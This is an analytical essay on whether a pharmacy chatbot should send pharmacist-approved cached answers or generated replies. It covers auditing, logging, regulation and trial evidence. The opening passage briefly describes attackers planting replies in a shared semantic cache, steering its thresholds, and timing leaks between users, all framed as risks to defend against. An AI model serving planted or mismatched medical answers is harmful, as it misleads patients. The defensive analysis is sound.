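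An attacker might also influence which approved answer the system sends. vCache's thresholds and promoted wordings both come from live traffic, so customers' messages can affect the matching, but not the answers themselves. At worst, a customer would receive an approved answer to a different question. The owner can limit this risk by locking the thresholds and wordings along with the answers, and changing them only after a review.

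The label on a reply needs the same protection. Singh and colleagues suggest marking entries in the dynamic tier that came from the static tier. If the chatbot relied on that mark to display "approved by a pharmacist", a fault in the dynamic tier could put the label on a planted reply. It would be safer for the dynamic tier to store only the approved answer's number and for the system to fetch the text from the read-only tier each time. The label could then never appear on text that the pharmacists hadn't released, and a correction or withdrawal would take effect under every promoted wording at once.

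### What separation, clean-up and short retention cost

Giving each customer a separate cache stops timing leaks and planted replies from crossing between customers. It also keeps Anna's reply from reaching other people, as long as the software enforces the separation correctly. How much computation is still saved depends on the type of cache. Prompt caches remain useful because each new message in a conversation repeats the earlier ones. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) cites data in which 9 to 60% of requests shared an opening with an earlier request from the same user, and up to 30% shared one with a request from a different user.

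Separation still slows prompt caches. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured delays to the first word of 2 to 9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and 8 to 39% on one with 70 billion, in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*. Yan and Zhang measured about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model. In most chats, these delays last a fraction of a second, which a pharmacy could easily accept.

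Giving each user a separate semantic cache removes nearly all of the benefit of caching, because one person rarely asks the same question twice, as Wu and colleagues point out. The pharmacy could keep the answer bank shared, since it contains no customer data, and drop the shared dynamic tier.

Removing personal details before matching preserves more of the savings. Song and colleagues found that this added only about 4% to the processing time. Chu and colleagues go further for prompt caches by keeping each entry private until software classifies it as safe to share. Both methods depend on software detecting what is private. It can easily find a phone number, but it may miss the private details in a sentence like "I'm the only midwife in the village and I've just started lithium".

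Removing too much personal detail from a question can also make the answer unsafe. If a mother asks whether her son Piotr, who is three and has asthma, can take ibuprofen, the system doesn't need his name. But without his age and asthma, the question looks like one from a healthy adult, and a cache could return the wrong answer. When such details matter, the system should use them to choose the answer and store nothing in a shared cache.

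Short retention limits how much a thief can take and how long a planted reply can do harm, but it leaves less to reuse. If a question comes up n times on average during the retention period, each stored reply serves about n later customers before it expires. The cache then answers a share n / (1 + n) of the requests for that question. Suppose the pharmacy's bank answers the 500 commonest questions and the rest follow the Zipf pattern. The dynamic tier would then receive about 40,000 questions a month:

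| How long the system keeps a reply | Questions answered from the dynamic tier each month |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Fewer than 1 |
| 5 minutes | 18 |
| 1 day | About 4,000 |
| 30 days | About 24,000 |

Wu and colleagues report that Alibaba's semantic cache defaults to ten seconds. At that setting, the pharmacy would get almost no benefit from the dynamic tier. The figures for longer periods are upper limits, because they assume the system recognises every rewording.

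If a call to the model costs one cent, keeping replies for a day saves the pharmacy at most $40 a month, and keeping them for 30 days saves $240. Those savings are very small for the risk of sending a customer someone else's details or a planted reply about aspirin. A company with a thousand times as many customers would save far more, and might reasonably keep a shared dynamic tier for questions about parking and deliveries.

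## What approval lets an auditor verify

Suppose a regulator asks the invented pharmacy to show that its chatbot gives safe advice. An auditor can read all 500 approved answers in about 83 hours and count how many contain a mistake that a careful reader would notice. With fresh generation, even all the replies the model wrote last month would be only a sample of what it can write, because next month's customers will ask new questions.

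### What a clean sample proves

For fresh generation, the auditor has to draw replies at random and work out how far to trust the result. If the model gives a faulty reply with probability p, the chance that n replies are all sound is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

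When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the sample would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

| Replies read, all sound | Upper limit on the failure rate | Faulty replies still possible in 100,000 | Reading time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 50 hours |
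| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 500 hours |

The rule assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If the reader notices only half of all missing warnings and finds none in 3,000 replies, the upper limit on their rate is 0.2% rather than 0.1%.

Rare topics are a bigger problem. If 1% of the replies are about children's medicines, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 on that topic. Even if all 30 were clean, they would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 10% on the topic where a mistake could do the most harm. Sampling that topic separately would be slow. If the model writes 40,000 replies a month, only 400 are about children's medicines, so collecting 3,000 would take seven and a half months. The pharmacy would probably have changed its model by then, and the auditor would have to start again. If the answer bank has 20 answers about children's medicines, the auditor can read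 them all in an afternoon.

A random sample also reveals little about users who reword a question until they get past the approved answers, because these users choose questions that ordinary customers rarely ask.

Reading the whole bank removes sampling uncertainty, but readers still miss mistakes. If 50 of the 500 answers contain a mistake and one reader catches nine in ten, five faulty answers remain. An equally good second reader who doesn't overlook the same mistakes would probably leave one or none. The auditor can also use software to compare the text customers receive with the text the pharmacists signed, character by character, for every answer in the bank.

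### Matching still needs a sample

An auditor can read all 500 answers without reviewing the questions that will trigger them. If the pharmacy's customers ask 50,000 different questions, there are 25 million possible question-and-answer pairs. The auditor may find no error in the answer about ibuprofen and paracetamol, yet it still misleads a customer who receives it after asking about aspirin.

So the auditor has to sample hits as well, and the rule of three also applies to them. If 3,000 random hits all fit the question, up to 0.1% of hits could still be false. The benchmark results for semantic caches suggest that the auditor will find some false hits, which raises the limit. Three false hits in 3,000 give an estimate of 0.1% and an upper limit of about 0.26%.

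The bank does make this sample quicker to check. A pharmacist has to judge every statement in a fresh reply, but already knows the text of a hit and only has to decide whether it suits the question. At ten seconds each, 3,000 hits take a little over eight hours, compared with 50 hours for 3,000 fresh replies. The saving shrinks when the question depends on earlier messages, because the pharmacist has to read those too.

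Because the stored answers are fixed, the auditor can also mark in advance those that would be dangerous in reply to the wrong question, such as any that permit a combination of medicines. The auditor can then check extra hits on those answers and extra hits that scored just above the threshold. The estimate of the overall error rate should exclude these extra checks because the auditor didn't choose them at random.

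The pharmacy could avoid sampling the matches by sending an approved answer only when the customer's wording is identical to one that a pharmacist has approved for it. With a dozen wordings per answer, that makes 6,000 pairs, which a pharmacist could read in about 17 hours. Coverage would fall sharply, because most customers would use a wording that hasn't been approved. Some pairs would also remain doubtful, since the same question can need a different answer if the customer has mentioned an ulcer.

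### Repeatable replies

Steven Ramirez, the consultant who praised Erica's repeatability, complained to American Banker that if you ask an AI bot the same question five times, "you get five different answers". He also said that the traditional models behind Erica can be validated and that a bank can track how they drift over time. A language model that always gave the same answer to the same question would not necessarily be as easy to audit.

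Engineers can make a model give the same reply to the same prompt. Some of the variation is deliberate, because models normally pick at random among the likely next words, and a developer can switch that off. Replies may still differ, and in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines published an explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects how the processor carries out the calculation, including the order in which it adds numbers.

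The order of addition matters because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps only four digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001. In a language model, a difference this small can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ too.

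Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs. When it used code that calculates the same way at every batch size, all 1,000 outputs matched. Morph, which sells a code-editing model, puts the overhead of this method at about 34%.

For an auditor, though, 1,000 identical replies to one prompt count as one observation. They show what the model writes for that prompt, but they are not evidence of how it would answer a different one. "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol?" and "Can I take ibuprofen with paracetamol if I'm 70?" are different prompts, and the model could answer the first well and the second badly every time. The prompt also includes the earlier conversation and any documents the system has looked up, so two customers who type the same words will often send the model different prompts.

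Repeatability still helps with investigations. If the pharmacy has kept the full prompt and can still access the same version of the model, an engineer can reproduce a reply that a customer complained about and test whether a change fixes it. A repeatable model will also resend a reply that a pharmacist has reviewed whenever it receives the identical prompt, but a store of approved answers could do that without running the model.

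### A record for each reply

An auditor who wants to sample hits, or to trace a mistake, needs to know what the system did each time. A useful record looks like this:

| What to record | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | 14 March, 21:07, conversation 58213 | Finding the earlier messages and, where possible, the customer |
| The question as typed | "is nurofen ok on top of panadol" | Judging whether the answer fitted |
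| Route taken | Hit in the static tier | Separating approved answers from unreviewed replies |
| Answer and version | Ibuprofen with paracetamol, version 3 | Finding everyone who received the same text |
| Approver and date | Second pharmacist, 2 February | Asking who checked what |
| Stored question, similarity score and threshold | 0.97, with a threshold of 0.95 | Finding doubtful matches |
| Model versions | The embedding model and, if it ran, the model that wrote the reply | Linking errors to an upgrade |

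The version of the embedding model matters even when no model wrote the reply. A new embedding model scores the same pair of questions differently, so a score of 0.97 doesn't mean the same thing before and after an upgrade. If the language model did write the reply, the record must also include the full prompt and the full text of the reply, because a version number can't replace them.

FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance for 2026 from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, suggests something similar for generative tools. Firms may want to log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. These suggestions don't include an approver or a similarity score.

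Take the ibuprofen answer that is dangerous with a certain blood-pressure medicine. If it is version 3, has been in use for 45 days and goes to 1,000 customers a month, the auditor traces the people affected in this order:

1. A search for version 3 finds about 1,500 conversations.
2. A second search finds conversations in which the system sent a copy of version 3, such as a translation.
3. A third finds replies that the model wrote with version 3 in its prompt. Someone has to read these, because the model may have left the mistake out.
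4. Staff look through the earlier messages for any mention of blood pressure, and contact those customers first.

If the text was right but went to the wrong customers, the version number isn't enough to identify them. To find people who asked about aspirin but received the answer about paracetamol, the auditor searches the questions matched to that answer for "aspirin" and its brand names, then reads those with the lowest match scores to check for misspellings.

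With fresh generation, each of the 1,500 replies would be worded differently, and the same mistake might appear in only some of them. Reading them all at a minute each would take 25 hours. The pharmacy could manage that for one known mistake, but it would have to repeat the work for every new one, and it couldn't check at all if it hadn't kept the replies.

Even with records, the pharmacy may not be able to warn anybody, because many customers never log in and the limits on keeping personal data apply to these records too. The pharmacy can keep the answer's version and the route for years and delete the customer's words much sooner, but then it can't check old conversations for false hits.

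### Who is responsible for a chatbot's words

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the decisive record was the customer's screenshot of his chat with the airline's chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in the chat that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. He bought full-price tickets, flew and applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, published on another page of its website, didn't allow claims after travel.

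Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

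Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it's unclear from the case whether a model generated the wrong answer or a person wrote it. This made no legal difference. The tribunal did find that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Prior approval could help a company on this point, because a record that two pharmacists and a lawyer had checked an answer against the leaflets would be evidence of care, although a court might still find the care inadequate. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts, and courts elsewhere may reason differently.

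An answer bank would have made the contradiction easier to find before Moffatt did, because someone could have compared the chatbot's stored answer about bereavement fares with the policy page.

### Approval before use in US finance

FINRA's Rule 2210, *Communications with the Public*, requires American brokerage firms to approve some texts before using them. A registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor at the firm, must approve any text that reaches more than 25 retail investors, mostly ordinary members of the public, within 30 days. The firm must record the principal's name, the date of approval, and the dates of first and last use. If no principal approved the text beforehand, the firm must record who prepared or distributed it.

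The rule doesn't require a principal to approve a text in advance if it neither recommends an investment nor promotes the firm's products or services. FINRA's example, in its published answers to common questions, is a text that only explains facts about a retirement account. A text that reaches 25 or fewer retail investors counts as correspondence, which a firm must supervise but needn't approve individually.

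FINRA said in May 2024 that a chatbot's messages can fall into any of its communication categories, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a standard chatbot response that goes to more than 25 retail investors a month is probably a retail communication, while a single investor's exchange with a chatbot is probably correspondence.

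On that reading, the rule is stricter about a stored answer than about a fresh one. This makes sense for human writers, since a mistake reaches thousands of people in a brochure but only one in a letter. It works less well for a model, which can make the same mistake in thousands of individual replies. A semantic cache could also take a reply past the rule's limit of 25 investors in 30 days without anyone noticing. If a model writes a promotional reply for one investor and the cache repeats it to 25 others in that period, a principal should probably have approved it before the first investor saw it.

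FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes to relax the requirement by letting each firm decide which kinds of retail communication need approval before use. Firms would weigh risk factors such as the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the text, and whether the text appears tailored to a particular person. Where they skipped prior approval, they would have to train staff, monitor what goes out and keep evidence that they had done so. One reason for the change is that AI can generate text quickly and in large volumes. The content standards would stay the same, and firms would remain responsible for the content.

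The comment period ended on 11 September. As of 1 December 2026, FINRA's *Notices* listed no adopted version, so the existing requirement still applied. FINRA has adopted a separate amendment to Rule 2210, on projections of investment performance, which takes effect in February 2027.

The notice also gives good evidence that thousands of communications broke the rules after a qualified person had approved them. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one first. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of 4,501 filed before first use, 24% were noncompliant.

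Most of the failures in the smaller group came from new firms. FINRA found 889 of their 1,295 first-year filings noncompliant, or 69%. Without those filings, the rate in that group falls to about 6%. A filing can break a disclosure rule without stating anything false, and firms file only some of their texts, so these figures don't apply to a pharmacy. But they suggest that an auditor should check how good the approvers are as well as whether somebody signed.

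In *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, Sarthak Gupta, a specialist in the risks of financial models, argues that the debate should be about whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the text, not about the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision. That is a better test than a signature, and an answer bank still makes it easier to pass. A firm with an answer bank can produce the complete list of texts and a sample of the matches between questions and stored answers, while a firm that relies on a generator can produce only samples.

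### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a chatbot's texts in advance. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use them to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise.

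Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor would want similar records from a semantic cache, which also searches a database and can return the wrong match.

These duties don't apply yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as some medical devices. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, Steptoe advises organisations to use the extra time to prepare.

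A chatbot that answers general questions about ibuprofen and opening hours is probably not high-risk, so the pharmacy may never be required to keep these logs. It would still need them to trace a wrong answer.

### Utah moves from approval to sampling

Utah is testing how far an AI system's record can justify relaxing prior approval. In two pilots that the Utah Department of Commerce has compared, an AI renews patients' existing prescriptions. Physicians approve its first decisions before they take effect, review later ones after they take effect, and finally check only a sample.

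The two companies that supply the AI work under different terms:

| Company | What the AI may do | Approval first | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew nearly 200 common medicines | The first 250 renewals in each class of drug | Review soon after issue, then sampling |
| Legion | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | The first 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Review of the next 1,000, with over 99% agreement, then random monthly samples |

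Accounts of the Doctronic pilot's stages differ slightly. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from a law firm, describes the pilot as moving straight from the first 250 renewals to random checks on about 10%. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's Medical Board in April that there was a stage between these two, and that Doctronic was still in the first, with a physician approving every renewal.

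By the rule of three, if physicians find nothing wrong with Legion's first 250 renewals, up to 1.2% of later ones could still be faulty. If the next 1,000 are also clean, that limit falls to 0.24%. But Legion can pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250, which is consistent with a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6%, and the second with nine in 1,000, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 1.6%. Some disagreements will be trivial, and in others the AI may be right, but a physician and the AI can also make the same mistake.

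Checking only a sample of prescriptions gives an individual patient little protection. If a physician checks 10% of prescriptions, nine in ten faulty ones go unseen. Sampling can still reveal that the system has got worse. If 1% of prescriptions are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty prescription.

The Medical Board objected that Doctronic's AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state has tried to limit the risk in other ways. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's AI can't change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and it must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for one. The agreement suspends some enforcement of licensing rules but leaves the company liable if a patient is harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence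 Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that companies can propose their own benchmarks, but the state has to approve them and publishes the agreement. Outsiders can therefore see what standard a pilot had to meet.

Approval of a stored answer covers the same text every time the system sends it. When physicians approve the first 250 renewals by Legion's AI, they protect those 250 patients and gain some evidence about later renewals, which they haven't approved. Like an answer bank, Legion's AI can only repeat what somebody has already written, in this case a prescription at the same dose. The physicians still have to check whether that prescription suits the patient now.

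## Comparing the two routes on evidence and expected harm

An audit can measure how often one company's chatbot goes wrong, but to learn which route serves people better, researchers have to test each on similar groups of users and compare the results. Few have done so. The closest trial tested a mental health chatbot.

### The Woebot trial

Woebot guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches them to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In October 2023 its maker, Woebot Health, began a two-week trial with 160 American adults. The trial randomly assigned 81 of them to a version in which a language model wrote replies and 79 to a rules-based version, without telling them which they had. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, describe how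 tightly the company controlled the model:

1. A classifier checked each message for signs that the user might harm themselves or others. If it found any, the model never saw the message, and the user could open a list of helplines.
2. A second classifier steered off-topic messages back to the exercise.
3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
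4. Microsoft's content filter checked the message and the reply, and other software checked the reply's format and looked for banned words.

| Measure | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that the chatbot reflected accurately | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
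| Exchanges per user | 267 | 342 |

The one large difference is in how well the chatbot understood people. After a user described a problem, Woebot summarized it and asked whether the summary was right, and the researchers counted the answers. They counted generously for both versions. In their example of a success, the user replied only "pretty much". The rules-based version misread 80 problems. These errors resemble false hits, except that Woebot asked before going on, so the user could correct the mistake.

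After the trial, the team read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the four rules in the prompt. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. Four replies were undesirable in other ways. Three were in Spanish, all to one user who had written in Spanish. The fourth went to a user who had said only that they were "hungover". Woebot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories", which is a bad thing to tell someone who may have a drinking problem. The reply still passed because it contained no diagnosis or medical advice and was neither offensive nor off-topic.

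All the authors worked for Woebot Health, and the study team judged whether the replies passed. The trial was too small to establish differences between the groups, and it didn't measure whether depression or anxiety improved. It also excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a suicide plan or intent, the users a bad reply could hurt most.

The main model, text-davinci-003, is now very old. Current models write far better, but companies tend to give them more freedom, and the model in this trial had very little. The results support generation within a narrow exercise and behind several checks, but they provide little evidence about a chatbot that answers whatever people ask.

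### Other trials of mental health chatbots

Most recent trials test one kind of chatbot against no chatbot. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, gave 140 people in Hong Kong ten conversations that psychologists had helped to write, while another 145 waited. After ten days the first group had fewer depressive symptoms than the second, but the difference was no longer significant at the one-month follow-up. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a generative therapy chatbot and ordinary ChatGPT both reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks, compared with no intervention.

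*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a generative chatbot by researchers who worked for the company developing it. The 125 participants, recruited through an online research panel, felt somewhat better after two weeks. But the study had no comparison group, so they might have improved anyway, and they could earn up to $275 for taking part. Only 16% of mental health chatbots built on language models have been rigorously tested to see whether they work, according to a review cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026).

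Researchers have tried to fill the gap by using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, to compare the average effect of each kind of chatbot. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29. In the table, higher numbers mean more improvement, with 0.2 a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The brackets show the plausible range for the true average.

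| Review and symptom | Rule-based | Language model or other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Du and colleagues, anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, depression | 0.59 (0.37 to 0.81) | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.76) |
| Gong and colleagues, anxiety | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.44) | 0.16 (−0.07 to 0.39) |

In the first review, the ranges for language models run from considerable harm to enormous benefit, so they don't show whether the models help or harm. The second review has narrower ranges, but its "AI-based" group includes older systems that use AI to interpret a message and may then pick a prewritten reply. Gong and colleagues recommend moving from rigid scripts to language models, although their own comparison shows no advantage for the AI group.

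*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots that retrieve stored replies, the design most like an answer bank, had the strongest and most reliable effect on depression. Generative chatbots may have had a large effect, but the estimate was too uncertain to tell.

None of these pooled results is a fair comparison, because the trials differed in their users, length and control groups. Several reviews that agree may also rely on the same evidence, since *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* found heavy overlap in the trials they include. Average symptoms can also fall even when replies seriously harm a few people.

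Interviews can provide information that averages miss. *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who used generative chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures, such as prewritten warnings and referrals to professionals, had disrupted the support they valued. One felt rejected, as if "you lost your last chance to talk to people". A clinician reading such a warning in advance would probably have approved it.

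### A bank replaces its scripted bot

The best recent comparison outside health comes from customer service. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) worked on the chatbot for a bank programme that pays customers for referring friends. The old bot sorted each request into one of 20 scenarios, then looked up the customer's records or sent prewritten advice. In the new bot, a model searches the programme's rules and the customer's records and writes the reply. For eight days the bank randomly assigned customers to one of the two bots, and each handled about 17,500 conversations. Reviewers who didn't know which bot they were reading then looked for errors in a sample of 747 interactions.

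| Result | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers who came back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Interactions with at least one error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| An action unrelated to what the customer needed | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| A question unrelated to what the customer needed | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| Advice unrelated to what the customer needed | 4.4% | 6.6% |
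| Critical errors, from a separate review | Not reported | 0.7% |

The old bot gave only prewritten advice, yet it made nearly three times as many errors as the generative bot. Irrelevant actions account for almost all of the difference. Irrelevant advice, the category closest to a false hit, was slightly more common with the generative bot, though that could be chance.

The last row is missing the scripted bot's critical-error rate, the figure that matters most for safety. A false promise about money can do more damage than an irrelevant menu, though both count as errors. Without that rate, the trial can't show which bot did more harm. The scripted bot also relied on simple classifiers and text patterns, so a bank with a better matcher might have avoided many of the bot's mistakes without generating any answers.

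The new bot isn't purely generative either. When a customer's referral is missing, one of its tools returns a reply template that the model must quote word for word. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, gives its assistants prewritten templates to adapt. In four of the five areas where Nubank uses these assistants, customers rated them within about ten points of expert staff. Nubank compared them with earlier AI assistants, so its results don't show how a scripted bot would have done.

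### How often generated replies are wrong

Published error rates for generated replies run from under 1% to over 90%, partly because researchers count different things. *WHBench* (2026) tested 22 models on women's health and counted any reply with an unsafe statement or omission. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) had 16 physicians judge chatbots' answers to questions patients might ask. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had 29 physicians rate how much good or harm each recommended action would do in cases that doctors had sent to specialists. The table's figures for these last two studies come from a summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026). *SARHAchat* (Yang, 2025) compared two versions of a sexual health chatbot.

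| Source | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| *WHBench* | An unsafe statement or omission | 12.8% to 90.8%, depending on the model |
| *First, do NOHARM* | Potential for severe harm | Up to 24.6% |
| *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* | An unsafe answer | 5% to 13% |
| Yang | Failing a safety check | 14.8% with simple prompting, 1.8% with the purpose-built version |
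| Stoianov and colleagues | A critical error | 0.7% |

The error rate of the bank's generative bot depends heavily on what counts as an error. Reviewers found some error in 9.3% of its interactions but a critical one in only 0.7%. In a separate test on harder requests, another model flagged 8.6% of the bot's answers for unsupported claims, distortions or broken rules.

How a company builds the system matters just as much. Yang's purpose-built chatbot failed in 3 of 169 conversations, while ChatGPT failed in 25 when simply prompted with the relevant documents. At the bank, the same test flagged 68.6% of the model's answers before training.

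Newer models have replaced the ones tested in the health benchmarks and probably make fewer mistakes. The benchmarks are also strict. In *First, do NOHARM*, more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A short approved answer might also fail such a test, but nobody seems to have graded approved answers this way.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults discussed their health with one of three Google chatbots. Medical safety was high for all three, even the one with minimal instructions. However, the authors worked for Google, and the participants were preparing to see a doctor, who could correct a mistake.

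So the hypothetical pharmacy has to measure its generator's error rate using its own system, its own customers' questions and its own definition of harm, rather than look it up.

### When an approved answer is safer

An approved answer can fail in two ways. It can go to the wrong question, or it can fit the question and be wrong. Let f be the share of hits that are false, a the chance that the approved answer is itself wrong or stale, and g the chance that a generated reply contains a harmful error. If all these mistakes are equally serious, the approved answer is safer when

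f + (1 − f)a < g

The factor (1 − f) is there so that a false hit isn't counted twice when the answer is also wrong.

Suppose f is 1.5%, a is 0.2% and g is 2%. Out of 100,000 hits, 1,500 send an answer to the wrong question. Of the other 98,500, 0.2% (197) send a wrong answer to the right question. That makes 1,697 failures (1.7%) with approved answers, slightly fewer than the 2,000 there would be if the model had written every reply.

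Now suppose the pharmacy switches to a better model and g falls to 1%. The same answer bank is suddenly the more dangerous route. Rearranging the formula gives the false-hit rate that the pharmacy would have to beat:

f < (g − a) / (1 − a)

| Generator's harmful-error rate | False-hit rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 2% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | No rate is low enough |

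A false-hit rate of 1.5% is realistic for a simple semantic cache. In tests by Xin and Abouelseoud, about 1.3% of chat hits and 2% of search hits were wrong at a threshold of 0.97, after their corrections for faulty labels. As models improve, a company has to improve its matching too if it wants to keep its answer bank worthwhile, and rewriting answers that are already correct won't help.

The difference also shrinks when few questions match. At 20% coverage, the overall rate is

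0.2 × 1.7% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 1.94%

which spares about 60 customers in 100,000. Even perfect answers with perfect matching would bring it down only to 1.6%, and the measured coverage of open-ended chat and search was often lower than 20%.

The pharmacy has to compare the two routes on the same questions, so g should be the model's error rate on the questions that the bank covers. If the model makes most of its mistakes on rare questions, that rate could be 1% even though its average over all questions is 2%. Approved answers that fail 1.7% of the time would then look like an improvement on the average, but at 60% coverage they would raise the overall error rate from 2% to 2.4%.

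It also needs enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.7% and 2%, the pharmacy would have to check about 31,000 replies from each route. Detecting a difference between 1% and 5% would take about 280 from each. If a few hundred replies show no clear difference, the pharmacy should probably decide on other grounds, such as how serious the mistakes are.

### Mistakes that differ in severity

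Suppose 10,000 customers ask about opening hours and 10,000 ask about combining medicines. The approved answers about opening hours are often out of date, while the model reads the hours from a live database. For medicines, the system sends an approved answer only if every medicine's name matches. The pharmacists decide that one dangerous answer about medicines is as bad as 500 wasted trips to a closed shop.

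| Topic | Wrong approved answers | Wrong generated replies | Harm from approved answers | Harm from generated replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Medicines | 30 | 200 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 330 | 300 | 15,300 | 100,100 |

The answer bank makes more mistakes but does far less harm. The best choice is to generate replies about opening hours and send approved answers about medicines, for a total harm of 15,100. The figure of 500 is a guess, but the pharmacists don't need to agree on it, because the answer bank does less harm overall as long as a mistake about medicines is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a wasted trip.

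A wrong answer is harder to notice when it is on the right topic. A customer who asks about hay fever tablets and gets an answer about parking notices at once and asks again. If they ask about taking aspirin with another medicine and the answer says only "Yes, you can take them together," they may not notice that it was written for a different pair. An approved answer that names both medicines gives them a chance to spot the mismatch.

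Woebot went further by asking users whether it had understood them. Suppose the pharmacy does the same and customers catch two in three false hits. Then only 0.5% of hits would mislead customers by answering the wrong question, and the total failure rate would fall from 1.7% to 0.7%, lower than even the generator with a 1% error rate. But everyone would have to take an extra step, including the 98.5% whose question the system had matched correctly.

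### When one wrong answer goes to everyone

If one of the pharmacy's 500 approved answers is wrong, the value of a depends on how often customers ask that question. Under the Zipf pattern assumed for the pharmacy, the most common question comes up about 8,800 times a month and the 500th about 18 times. A wrong answer to the most common question would make about 15% of all hits wrong, compared with 0.03% for the 500th. Setting a at 0.2%, or one in 500, would ignore this difference. The pharmacy should therefore weight each answer by how often the system sends it, and have a second pharmacist reread the most frequently sent answers first.

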